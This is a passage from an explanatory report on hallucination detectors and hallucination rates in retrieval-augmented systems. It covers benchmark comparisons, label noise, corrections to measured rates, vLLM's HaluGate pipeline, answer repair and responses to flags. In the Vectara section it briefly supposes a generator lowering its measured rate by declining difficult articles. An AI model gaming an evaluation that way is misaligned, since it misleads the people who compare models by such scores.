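| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8B | 82.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | Not stated | 84.3 | 75.9 |

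The HalluGuard figures are the final ones that Bergeron and colleagues published in July 2026. HalluGuard scores 0.4 points higher than MiniCheck 7B on RAGTruth and slightly lower overall. The RAGTruth part has 1,269 unsupported claims, so chance alone can move a score by about a point either way, and the lead is weak evidence that HalluGuard is better there. Fine-tuning also contributed less on RAGTruth than elsewhere. Qwen3-4B, the model HalluGuard was fine-tuned from, scored 83.7% on RAGTruth and 73.8% overall.

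MiniCheck 7B, a larger successor to the models described earlier, took first place in an early update to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The best average has since risen by only about two points, though the best RAGTruth score has risen by more than four. On the ExpertQA dataset, every leading system scores between 59% and 61%. Its claims may be unusually hard, or its labels may follow a standard that no detector matches.

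Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they took precautions against biasing the results in its favor. They froze the system before the test, ran each claim once and released every verdict, so anyone can recompute the score. They report a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. The five leading decision models all score within that range, so their order could easily change on another sample of claims.

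### Similar scores with different errors

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Jev passed more of the unsupported claims (23.2%, against 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra) but wrongly rejected fewer of the supported ones. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93.

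The sample contains 45 claims from each dataset, and only four of the RAGTruth claims are unsupported. A different verdict on one of those four would move the average over all eleven datasets by 1.1 points. The test therefore can't show that the two models are equally accurate, but the difference in how many unsupported claims they accept is too large to ignore.

GauntletScore showed the same trade-off on the full test set. It caught 77% of unsupported claims and kept 82% of supported ones, while one of its decision models, used alone, caught 67% and kept 89%. The gain was largest on news summaries of several sentences, where GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and the single model caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from checking a summary sentence by sentence, which exposed single errors in otherwise correct text, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. But on WiCE,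 GauntletScore rejected many fair paraphrases and kept only 71% of supported claims, compared with 88% for the single model.

### Requested and organic hallucinations

GPT-3.5 wrote the hallucinations in HaluEval after being told to answer wrongly. Chen and colleagues compared several detectors on HaluEval and on two datasets of hallucinations that models produced without being told to: the question-answering part of RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores.

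| Detector | HaluEval (requested) | RAGTruth (organic) | TRIVIA+ (organic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect at detecting hallucinations that GPT-3.5 had been asked to produce, but mediocre at detecting organic ones, which it produced unprompted. The detector probably learned how GPT-3.5 writes when asked to make errors, which requires no comparison with the source. A plot of an encoder's internal representations of the answers supports this explanation. The requested hallucinations form a group separate from the correct answers, while the organic ones are mixed in with them.

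Part of the gap comes from the base rate. Half of HaluEval's answers are bad, against 35% of TRIVIA+'s, and F1 rises with the base rate. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval and 0.52 on TRIVIA+. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned model's AUROC also fell, from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+, so organic errors really are harder for it.

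The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, beat the fine-tuned model on TRIVIA+ without any training on labelled examples. It did so even though Chen and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model an advantage by choosing its cut-off to maximise F1 on the test set. Training did help on RAGTruth. Adding three examples to the judge's prompt made almost no difference on any of the three datasets.

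### Sources over 5,000 characters

Every detector in the study had a lower F1 on TRIVIA+ when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, which is roughly 800 words.

| Detector | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |

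The judge's lower F1 on long sources may reflect a drop in the share of hallucinated answers, from 40% with short sources to 28% with long ones, rather than any loss of accuracy. If the judge's error rates on hallucinated and faithful answers were the same at every length, that drop alone would lower its F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64. This is almost exactly the decline that Chen and colleagues measured and called sharp.

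The same calculation explains less than half of the fine-tuned model's fall. A likely cause of the rest is that Chen and colleagues had to leave out the longest 16% of the training examples. ReDeEP, the probe that reads attention weights, couldn't process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers on a graphics processor with 95 gigabytes of memory, because its memory use grows with the square of the text's length.

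Hobbs and Hinson's results are easier to interpret because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy fell from 81% on sources under 200 words to 77% on those of 800 words or more, and the single decision model's fell from 80% to 75%. The mix of datasets also changes with source length, so length may not explain all of the decline.

### Noisy labels in tests and in training

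Chen and colleagues also replaced the human labels in their test set with worse ones to see how the measured scores would change. One set came from an LLM judge that agreed with the human labels only 75% of the time. They made another by flipping 15% of the human labels at random. The table again shows F1 scores.

| Detector | Human labels | LLM judge's labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
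| LLM judge with optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

A detector with an F1 of 0.69 against human labels scores 0.93 when the judge's labels are treated as correct. The two most inflated scores belong to detectors that use modified versions of the same judge's prompt, so they repeat its mistakes, which are then counted as correct. The fine-tuned model's score rose least. A high score against machine labels can therefore reflect a detector's similarity to the judge rather than its accuracy.

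Randomly flipping labels made every detector look worse than it was. Human disagreement distorted scores less. Scores changed by less than 0.02 when Chen and colleagues used the labels of selected annotators who had dissented from the final verdict, and fell by 0.03 to 0.06 when they drew dissenting labels at random from all annotators.

Every kind of noise in the training data lowered the fine-tuned model's F1, from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The judge given three examples lost less than 0.01, presumably because it sees so few labels.

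### OpenHalDet and the generator's own signals

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open generators. Most of these detectors measure the generator's uncertainty or read its hidden states, and do not compare the answer with the source. The table shows the AUROC of five of them on answers to RAGTruth prompts.

| Detector | Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
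|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Hidden states | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The best detector depends on the generator. PRISM leads on one Llama model and comes last of the five on Qwen3 8B, while MIND does the reverse. The highest scores come from detectors that use the generator's hidden states, but several such detectors score below perplexity, which uses only the probabilities the generator assigned to its own words. Hallucinations are harder to detect in summaries of news articles, where no detector scores above 0.70 with any generator.

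GPT-4o mini labelled the answers in OpenHalDet, so the detectors' scores are weaker evidence than scores from human-labelled tests. They are probably less inflated than the judges' scores in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because most of these detectors do not assess answers the way an LLM judge does. But several of the hidden-state detectors were also trained on GPT-4o mini's labels and could have picked up its biases.

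### Older detectors on RAGTruth++

Established detectors score much worse on RAGTruth++, the relabelled set with ten times as many marked spans. Yu and colleagues ran five systems on RAGTruth++ and on their own RAGTruth-Enhance.

| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall, RAGTruth++ | Precision, RAGTruth-Enhance | Recall, RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
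| HHEM | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| MetaQA | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| SelfCheckGPT, adapted | 0.84 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

On RAGTruth++, HHEM and LettuceDetect missed about three in four of the answers that contained hallucinations, though nearly every answer they flagged did contain one. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini found 63%. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, so it may have learned to accept the kinds of error the original annotators left unmarked. HHEM scored each answer as a whole, with its standard cut-off of 0.5. A stricter cut-off would have caught more hallucinations, but with somewhat lower precision.

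HHEM and LettuceDetect regain much of the recall on RAGTruth-Enhance that they lost on RAGTruth++. One reason may be that RAGTruth-Enhance includes the restaurant descriptions, which RAGTruth++ leaves out. Errors in these descriptions are probably easier to find, since RT4CHART had an F1 of 0.93 on them, against 0.81 on question answering and 0.74 on summaries. RT4CHART's lead on RAGTruth++ is more convincing than its result on RAGTruth-Enhance, because Yu and colleagues built both RT4CHART and RAGTruth-Enhance.

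### FaithBench and FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues tested the same detectors on four sets of summaries. The older sets contain summaries from earlier models, while FaithBench's come from models that were current in 2024. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy (%) when it judged a whole summary at once.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
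| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |

On FaithBench, HHEM and MiniCheck 7B do little better than guessing. Splitting the summaries into claims raised HHEM's FaithBench score to 66.7%, close to the best ordinary judge's 68.8%. Checking one claim may be easier for a small model than checking a paragraph. Splitting also raised MiniCheck 7B's FaithBench score, but lowered its average over the four sets.

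FaithJudge reaches 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench by giving the judge labelled errors from other summaries of the same article. Even with this help, it flagged only 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, missing about one in five, and it wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It also flagged 38 of the 67 summaries that annotators called questionable.

A detector's errors also affect comparisons between generators. Tamber and colleagues used human labels to rank FaithBench's ten generators by how many of their summaries contained hallucinations of any kind, then compared this ranking with automatic ones. Vectara's leaderboard, which uses HHEM, reversed the human order for 16 of the 45 pairs of generators, and FaithJudge reversed it for six.

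### Changing one number or one negation

Benchmarks built from errors that models made on their own mix long fabrications with small mistakes. A controlled test can isolate the small mistakes by changing one detail in a correct answer. *Stop Treating Your RAG Grounding Score as a Safety Net*, an article on the programming site CodeCut, tested the smaller version of LettuceDetect this way on question-answering examples from RAGTruth.

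| Answers tested | Flagged | Same kind of answers, unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark hallucinations | 75 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| One number changed | 48 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| One negation flipped | 17 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Flipping a negation hardly changed how often the detector flagged an answer. Changing "you can follow these steps" to "you cannot follow these steps" left one answer's risk score at 0.000. Changing the boiling time for potatoes from 15 to 25 minutes raised the score only to 0.010. A detector with these weaknesses could pass a museum answer that changed the opening year to 1975 or said that the museum does not close on Mondays.

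One likely reason detectors miss wrong digits and flipped negations is that these errors are small. The unsupported text in RAGTruth's bad answers has a median length of 134 characters, so a detector trained on RAGTruth gets far more examples of long inventions than of single wrong digits. A flipped negation also leaves almost every word matching the source.

This is a small test of one detector, and the edits are artificial. A generator would not often make a mistake like "You cannot follow these steps." The article did not test larger models, which are better at reading negation, so the results may not hold for them.

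Hobbs and Hinson found that GauntletScore's simple rule for comparing numbers rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. Such rules can fail because the same number can be written in different ways, such as the "2,000 feet" and "2000 feet" that caused AlignScore to make an error.

### Why rankings differ between benchmarks

Changing the metric can reverse a ranking of detectors even when the claims and verdicts stay the same. On the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, only 8% of claims are unsupported. We can use Hobbs and Hinson's published rates to compare GauntletScore with one of the decision models inside it.

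| | GauntletScore | Single decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 90.8% | 78.9% |
| Supported claims kept | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Precision | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

GauntletScore scores higher on balanced accuracy but lower on F1. Because supported claims are so common, it raises about eight extra false alarms for each extra unsupported claim it catches. Results also depend on the averaging method. Do Rosario and Atef got 73.3% for Jev when they averaged scores across datasets, and 79.3% when they pooled all the claims first.

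The cut-off explains the conflicting results for SelfCheckGPT. On RAGTruth, Chen and colleagues measured a recall of at least 0.92 and a precision of about 0.21. Yu and colleagues, using relabelled RAGTruth answers, measured a recall below 0.2 and a precision above 0.8. The teams used different versions of the method, but they also chose the cut-off differently. Chen and colleagues set it to maximise F1, which led the detector to flag almost everything, whereas Yu and colleagues fixed it at 0.5.

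Tuning a confidence cut-off on the test data also inflates the score. A system built by do Rosario and Atef keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the remaining claims to GPT-6 Astra. It scored 75.8% when they tuned the cut-off on the claims used for scoring, and 74.1% when they tuned it on other claims. The 1.7-point difference is larger than the gap between the first and fifth decision models on the leaderboard.

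Tests also differ in how they treat the human labels. FaithBench's original test counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as faithful, and its best detectors were right only about half the time. Tamber and colleagues dropped both groups and used the majority label. Their best ordinary judge reached 69%, but they also used different prompts and models, so the label rule probably explains only part of the difference.

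Detectors may do worse on text from newer models, whose errors could be subtler. The steep fall in detector scores from the older datasets to FaithBench fits this idea but does not prove it, since FaithBench's articles were also chosen to be hard. Disagreements between HHEM, GPT-4o and other detectors guided the selection, which lowers those detectors' scores.

Overlap between training and test data can inflate scores. LettuceDetect and HHEM were both trained on RAGTruth's training portion, which has the same tasks, generators and annotators as its test portion. HHEM still scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth summaries, so the overlap did not help it much. The test labels of LLM-AggreFact are also public. Hobbs and Hinson can't rule out that the commercial models they used were trained on them, and the same doubt applies to every system on the leaderboard.

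### What a score predicts about a new domain

A large difference between two detectors tends to hold on other data. In Tamber and colleagues' test of whole summaries, GPT-4o beat MiniCheck 7B on all four datasets, and MiniCheck 7B beat HHEM on all four. A small difference doesn't hold reliably. Clef ranks second among the decision models, with an average half a point below that of nimble-v4-max, but it beats nimble-v4-max on four of the eleven datasets and ties with it on one. An operator can therefore use a leaderboard to rule out weak detectors, but not to choose among the top ones.

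A detector's absolute score transfers poorly from one dataset to another. Nimble-v4-max scores 90.5% on RAGTruth and 60.4% on ExpertQA, so its average of 79.5% would have predicted neither well. A hospital or a bank also can't work out from balanced accuracy alone how many unsupported claims will get through, or how many flags its staff will have to dismiss. Those numbers depend on the detector's two error rates on the new text and on the share of claims there that are unsupported.

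The only direct way to find a detector's error rates in a new domain is to label a sample from that domain, and the sample has to be fairly large. If a detector catches 80 of 100 unsupported claims, the 95% margin of error on that 80% rate is about 8 percentage points either way. Where 5% of claims are unsupported, an operator would have to label about 2,000 claims to find 100 unsupported ones. Labelling only the claims that the detector flags would take less work, but it would measure only precision, not how many unsupported claims the detector missed.

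## Hallucination rates and detectors in deployed systems

Published hallucination rates for models and products range from about 3% to more than 30%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the source documents, the unit counted and the detector, so two rates are rarely directly comparable. Most rates are the share of outputs that an automatic detector flagged, because few teams can pay people to check thousands of outputs. Operators also run detectors on live answers and have to decide what to do with the flagged ones.

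### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has ranked generators by hallucination rate since 2023. Each generator summarises the same articles, and its rate is the share of its summaries that Vectara's commercial HHEM flags.

The first version of Vectara's test used 1,000 articles. As models improved, the best ones scored too closely for the test to separate them. Vectara then built a new set of 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are simple, such as a personal account of panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a page from a chip manual explaining which pins set the order of boot modes. The new prompt also tells the generator not to infer anything and to keep the summary under 20% of the article's length.

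Measured hallucination rates rose sharply on Vectara's new leaderboard. When it launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Rates rose because the new articles were harder, and they were higher on long and complex articles. Vectara re-tested many models from the old leaderboard, so the increase was not due to the models becoming worse.

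Longer articles can raise the share of summaries that contain a hallucination, even if each claim is equally likely to be wrong, because they allow longer summaries with more claims.

It is less clear why strong reasoning models did worse than a small, cheap one. The reasoning models may draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids, but the launch results don't test this.

A generator can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to summarise difficult articles. The prompt gives it a fixed sentence to return when it can't summarise a text, and Vectara leaves those articles out of the calculation. Suppose a generator hallucinates on half of the hardest tenth of the articles and on 5% of the rest. Its rate is 9.5% if it summarises everything and 5% if it declines the hardest tenth. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, and its launch chart included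 only models that summarised at least 95%.

The larger set reduces sampling error but does not correct HHEM's mistakes. For a true flag rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 articles and 0.7 with 7,731.

### The same models on other tests

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) updated the FACTS Grounding test and combined it with tests of memory, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average score across the four tests, 68.8%. On grounding alone, which measures how well a model keeps to a supplied document, VentureBeat reports 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 74.2% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model made 55% fewer errors on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test. An operator who chose a model by its overall score could therefore get one that is less faithful to supplied documents.

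Tamber and colleagues run another leaderboard that uses FaithJudge to check summaries, answers to questions and descriptions written from data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a hallucination rate of 6.7% on one test and fails 25.8% of the time on FACTS Grounding. The tests use different documents and judges, and FACTS Grounding also fails responses that don't address the user's request, so some of the 25.8% are not hallucinations. These rates are useful for comparing models within one test, but an operator can't use them to predict how often a model will hallucinate in a product.

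### Legal research tools and hospital summaries

Tests of finished products cover the search component and the product's instructions as well as the model. In a widely quoted 2024 Stanford test, commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Voss (2026), in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, gives this range in the present tense, but those figures describe products from two years earlier.

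In a 2026 medRxiv preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a more recent product, a tool in Epic's health record software that summarises patients' notes. They used 706 summaries from a system of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automatic detector split the summaries into small factual statements and flagged 11.79% of the statements as hallucinated.

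The "twelve percent" in that headline is the share of statements the detector flagged, not the share of summaries. The detector checked 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, about 60 per summary, and flagged an average of about seven per summary. The share of summaries with at least one flagged statement is probably far above 12%.

The evidence for the detector's accuracy is limited. The team developed it on 30 summaries and validated it on another five, where it agreed with physicians on 286 of 295 statements. If the detector made errors equally often elsewhere, the true rate would be about 8.7% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and about 14.8% if all nine were misses. Five summaries may also be unrepresentative, so the uncertainty is wider than this range.

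The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. A summary could be faithful to the notes it used and still omit something important, and checking its claims one by one would not reveal the omission. Physicians in another hospital study did look for omissions. According to TechTarget, 11 physicians in this ten-week pilot at Stanford received overnight drafts from a system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epocrates reports that the most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and made-up content (2%). Some of the missing information was about events that happened after the system wrote the draft.

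### How detector errors distort a rate

If a detector has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, the rate it measures is

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.8 and wrongly flags 10% of grounded answers, and 2% of all answers are hallucinated. The measured hallucination rate, which is the share of answers flagged, is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.114, or 11.4%. Most of the flagged answers are grounded, because there are 49 grounded answers for every hallucinated one. Only 0.016 / 0.114, or 14%, of the flags are correct.

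| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 14% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 47% |
| 35% | 34.5% | 81% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 89% |

These error rates are realistic. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a detector that caught 78.5% of the answers containing hallucinations in RAGTruth's test set and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. About 35% of the answers in that set contain hallucinations, so 81% of the detector's flags were correct. With the same error rates, only about one flag in seven would be correct on a product where 2% of answers contain hallucinations.

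False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If a generator's true hallucination rate halved from 4% to 2%, the rate measured with this detector would fall only from 12.8% to 11.4%.

A detector with few false alarms and low recall makes the measured rate too low. On the relabelled RAGTruth++ answers, HHEM raised almost no false alarms but found only 27% of the bad answers. With those error rates, it would measure a true rate of 20% as about 5%.

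Rankings of generators by measured hallucination rate are reliable only if the detector has the same error rates on every generator. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations from both generators, but wrongly flags 10% of good answers from generator A and only 6% of those from generator B, perhaps because B copies more of the source's wording. If A's true hallucination rate is 2% and B's is 4%, the measured rates are 11.4% and 9.0%, so B ranks first even though it hallucinates more often.

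### Correcting the rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02, which is exactly the true rate of 2%. In practice, an operator has only estimates of r and f, and the result is very sensitive to f when bad answers are rare.

Suppose the operator estimates f from 500 good answers and the detector flags 50 of them. The estimate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The corrected rate would be 5.5% if f is really 7.4%, and an impossible −1.8% if f is really 12.6%. To narrow the margin on f to half a point, the operator would need nearly 14,000 labelled good answers, and the corrected rate would still range from 1.3% to 2.7%.

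Labelling a random sample by hand can give a much tighter estimate than using the same number of labels to correct the detector's rate. Among 500 random answers, an annotator would find about ten bad ones, which gives a rate of 2% with a margin of about 1.2 points. This depends on accurate annotators, because their false alarms inflate a low rate just as the detector's do.

Recall is hard to measure in a live system because few of the answers a detector passes are bad. Among 10,000 answers with 200 bad ones, this detector passes 8,860, of which 40 are bad. A reviewer who checked 500 of the passed answers would expect to find about two bad ones, too few to estimate how many the detector misses.

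The formula also assumes that r and f are the same in the labelled sample and in live traffic. A new generator, longer documents or a different mix of questions can change both. The correction works best when the true rate is high, the detector is much better than guessing, and the labelled sample comes from the system the operator is measuring.

### HaluGate in a live pipeline

vLLM, an open-source project whose software runs language models on servers, describes a detector called HaluGate that checks answers before users receive them. It is designed for generators that call tools, such as a database lookup, and it treats the tool's reply as the source. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns "1887-1889" and a height of 330 metres, but the generator answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate handles this in five steps.

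1. A small classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether it calls for a factual check. Requests for poems or help with code skip the remaining steps.
2. The software collects the tool's reply, the question and the finished answer.
3. A token tagger modelled on LettuceDetect marks the unsupported words, here "1950" and "500 meters".
4. An NLI classifier compares each marked span with the source. It labels a span as a contradiction or as neutral, and drops the flag if the source entails it.
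5. The software applies the operator's chosen action. It can add a warning to the response's technical header, put a warning in the text, block the answer, or only record the flag.

If the first classifier calls for a check but there is no tool reply, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified, because it has nothing to compare the answer with.

| Step | Median delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
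| Classify the prompt | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Collect the source | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Tag the answer | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Label the spans | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

These delays are small next to vLLM's figure of 5 to 30 seconds for writing an answer. But tagging takes longer with longer sources, about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000, so the totals in the table must be for fairly short sources. Blocking bad answers can add a much longer wait. Many products show words as the generator writes them, but to block an answer, the operator has to hold back the text until the check is finished, so the user sees nothing until the whole answer is written.

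HaluGate's accuracy is a bigger limitation than its speed. Its tagger has an F1 of 0.59. By vLLM's account, the tagger misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. The NLI step can remove wrong flags, but it may also remove some correct ones. It checks only spans the tagger has already marked, so close to half of hallucinations would still reach users. vLLM gives no score for the two steps together.

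The prompt classifier can also cause misses. It correctly labeled 96.4% of its validation prompts, but when it mistakes a factual question for a creative one, no later step checks the answer.

### Repairing an answer after a flag

A system can try to correct a flagged answer instead of blocking it. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested this on the 916 RAGTruth answers that their detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims and prompted Qwen-2.5-32B to estimate the probability that the source supported each one. They then compared three ways of repairing the claims with a probability below 0.5.

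One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison sentence but not the date of her arrest.

- Deletion removed the whole claim, including the correct half.
- Substitution replaced it with the closest text from the source, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
- Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

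Before accepting a substitution or a rewrite, the system checked the new text for names, dates and numbers absent from the source, then for support. If a rewrite failed, the system tried a substitution, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. It deleted more than half of the claims sent for rewriting (1,642 of 3,014).

The system's weakest part was the model that chose which claims to repair. Against RAGTruth's human labels, it found 85.8% of the unsupported claims (recall), but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported (precision). Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 raised precision only to 46.4% and lowered recall to 78.9%. Because of these false alarms, the system also edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that the annotators had marked as clean. When the system repaired claims by deleting them, those clean answers kept an average of 74.6% of their text.

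The original RAGTruth annotators missed many errors, so some of these edits were probably justified. The true precision is likely higher than 40.1%, but it isn't possible to tell from the study how much higher.

A repair can be bad even when the detector correctly flags a claim. One claim described a restaurant's ambience as classy and casual, which the source did not support. Substitution replaced it with a sentence that described the menu as "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence was faithful to the source, but it changed the subject and turned praise into a complaint.

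### Judges that disagree about the repairs

Three LLM judges from different developers assessed the repaired answers, which no one labelled by hand. The table shows the share of answers in which each judge found a hallucination.

| Version | Text kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
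| Substitution | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

The methods rank in the same order under all three judges. Deletion leaves the fewest hallucinations and the least text, while rewriting leaves the most of both. But deletion lowers the hallucination rate by 39 points with Qwen as the judge and by only 4 with Gemma.

The large improvement in Qwen's verdicts may be partly an artefact, because Qwen also selected the claims to repair. The system had therefore already removed or changed the claims that Qwen was most likely to reject. The judges from other developers are a fairer test, but they are also far too strict by RAGTruth's standard. Of the original answers that human annotators marked as clean, Llama passed 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. Gemma rejects nearly everything, so its verdicts can hardly show an improvement even if there is one.

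A system can also lower its hallucination rate by saying less. Deleting every claim would bring the rate to zero but leave the user without an answer. The study did not measure whether readers found the repaired answers complete or useful, so its results don't show which method is best for them.

### Blocking, warning, rewriting and human review

The right response to a flag depends on how often flags are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 2% of answers contain hallucinations, and a detector has a recall of 0.8 but also flags 10% of good answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 1,140, of which 160 contain hallucinations and 980 are false alarms. It misses another 40 answers that contain hallucinations.

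| Action | Effect of a correct flag | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The user gets no answer | The user loses a good answer |
| Warn | The user can check the answer | The user wastes time or stops trusting warnings |
| Rewrite | The user may get a corrected answer | A good answer may lose content or gain an error |
| Human review | A reviewer can correct the answer | The user waits and the reviewer's time is wasted |

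Blocking withholds about six good answers for every bad one it stops, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than six times as much harm as a missing good one. That could easily be the case for a drug dose, but probably not for a museum's opening hours. If the true hallucination rate were 35%, 81% of flags would be right, and blocking would be worthwhile even if a bad answer did only a quarter as much harm as a missing good one.

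A false warning does less damage than wrongly withholding an answer, since the user can still read the answer. But if six warnings in seven are false, users will probably learn to ignore them. Marking the suspect words and showing the relevant source text helps, because the user can then check one detail instead of the whole answer. HaluGate puts its warnings in headers, so users are warned only if the application reads the headers and displays a message.

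Rewriting suits cases where most of a flagged answer is sound and a partly wrong correction would do little harm. Mistakes in rewriting are harder to notice than mistakes in the other actions, because a user who sees only the edited answer can't tell that something is missing. Keeping the original answer available would reduce this risk.

Human review is the most flexible option, but false alarms make it time-consuming. At three minutes per answer, reviewing 1,140 flagged answers takes 57 hours and finds at most 160 bad ones. A second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would reduce the queue to 226 answers, of which 128 would be bad. However, the number of bad answers that escape review would rise from 40 to 72, and detectors that share blind spots would do worse.

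Reviewers also miss errors in fluent text. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot of AI-written summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians, but senior physicians who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. An operator who judges a system by how little reviewers edit its output could therefore overestimate its accuracy when reviewers trust it too much.

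## Proofs from computability that every model must err somewhere

Every detector and reviewer described so far lets some unsupported claims through. Better generators would produce fewer of them, but several papers use the theory of computation to argue that every generator must produce some. The best-known proof shows that every model errs on some input in some possible world. That is much weaker than showing that a model errs often or on a particular task.

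### The formal world

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) avoid having to define truth in ordinary language by working with functions on strings of text. A function is computable if some program finishes with the right output for every input. They treat a language model as a computable function from strings to strings and ignore how it works inside. They represent the truth as another function, f, which assigns exactly one correct output f(s) to each string s. The "formal world" of f is the set of all pairs (s, f(s)).

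Training gives the model pairs from this world, one after another. Let hᵢ be the model's state after i pairs. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

for every i, there is a string s such that hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s)

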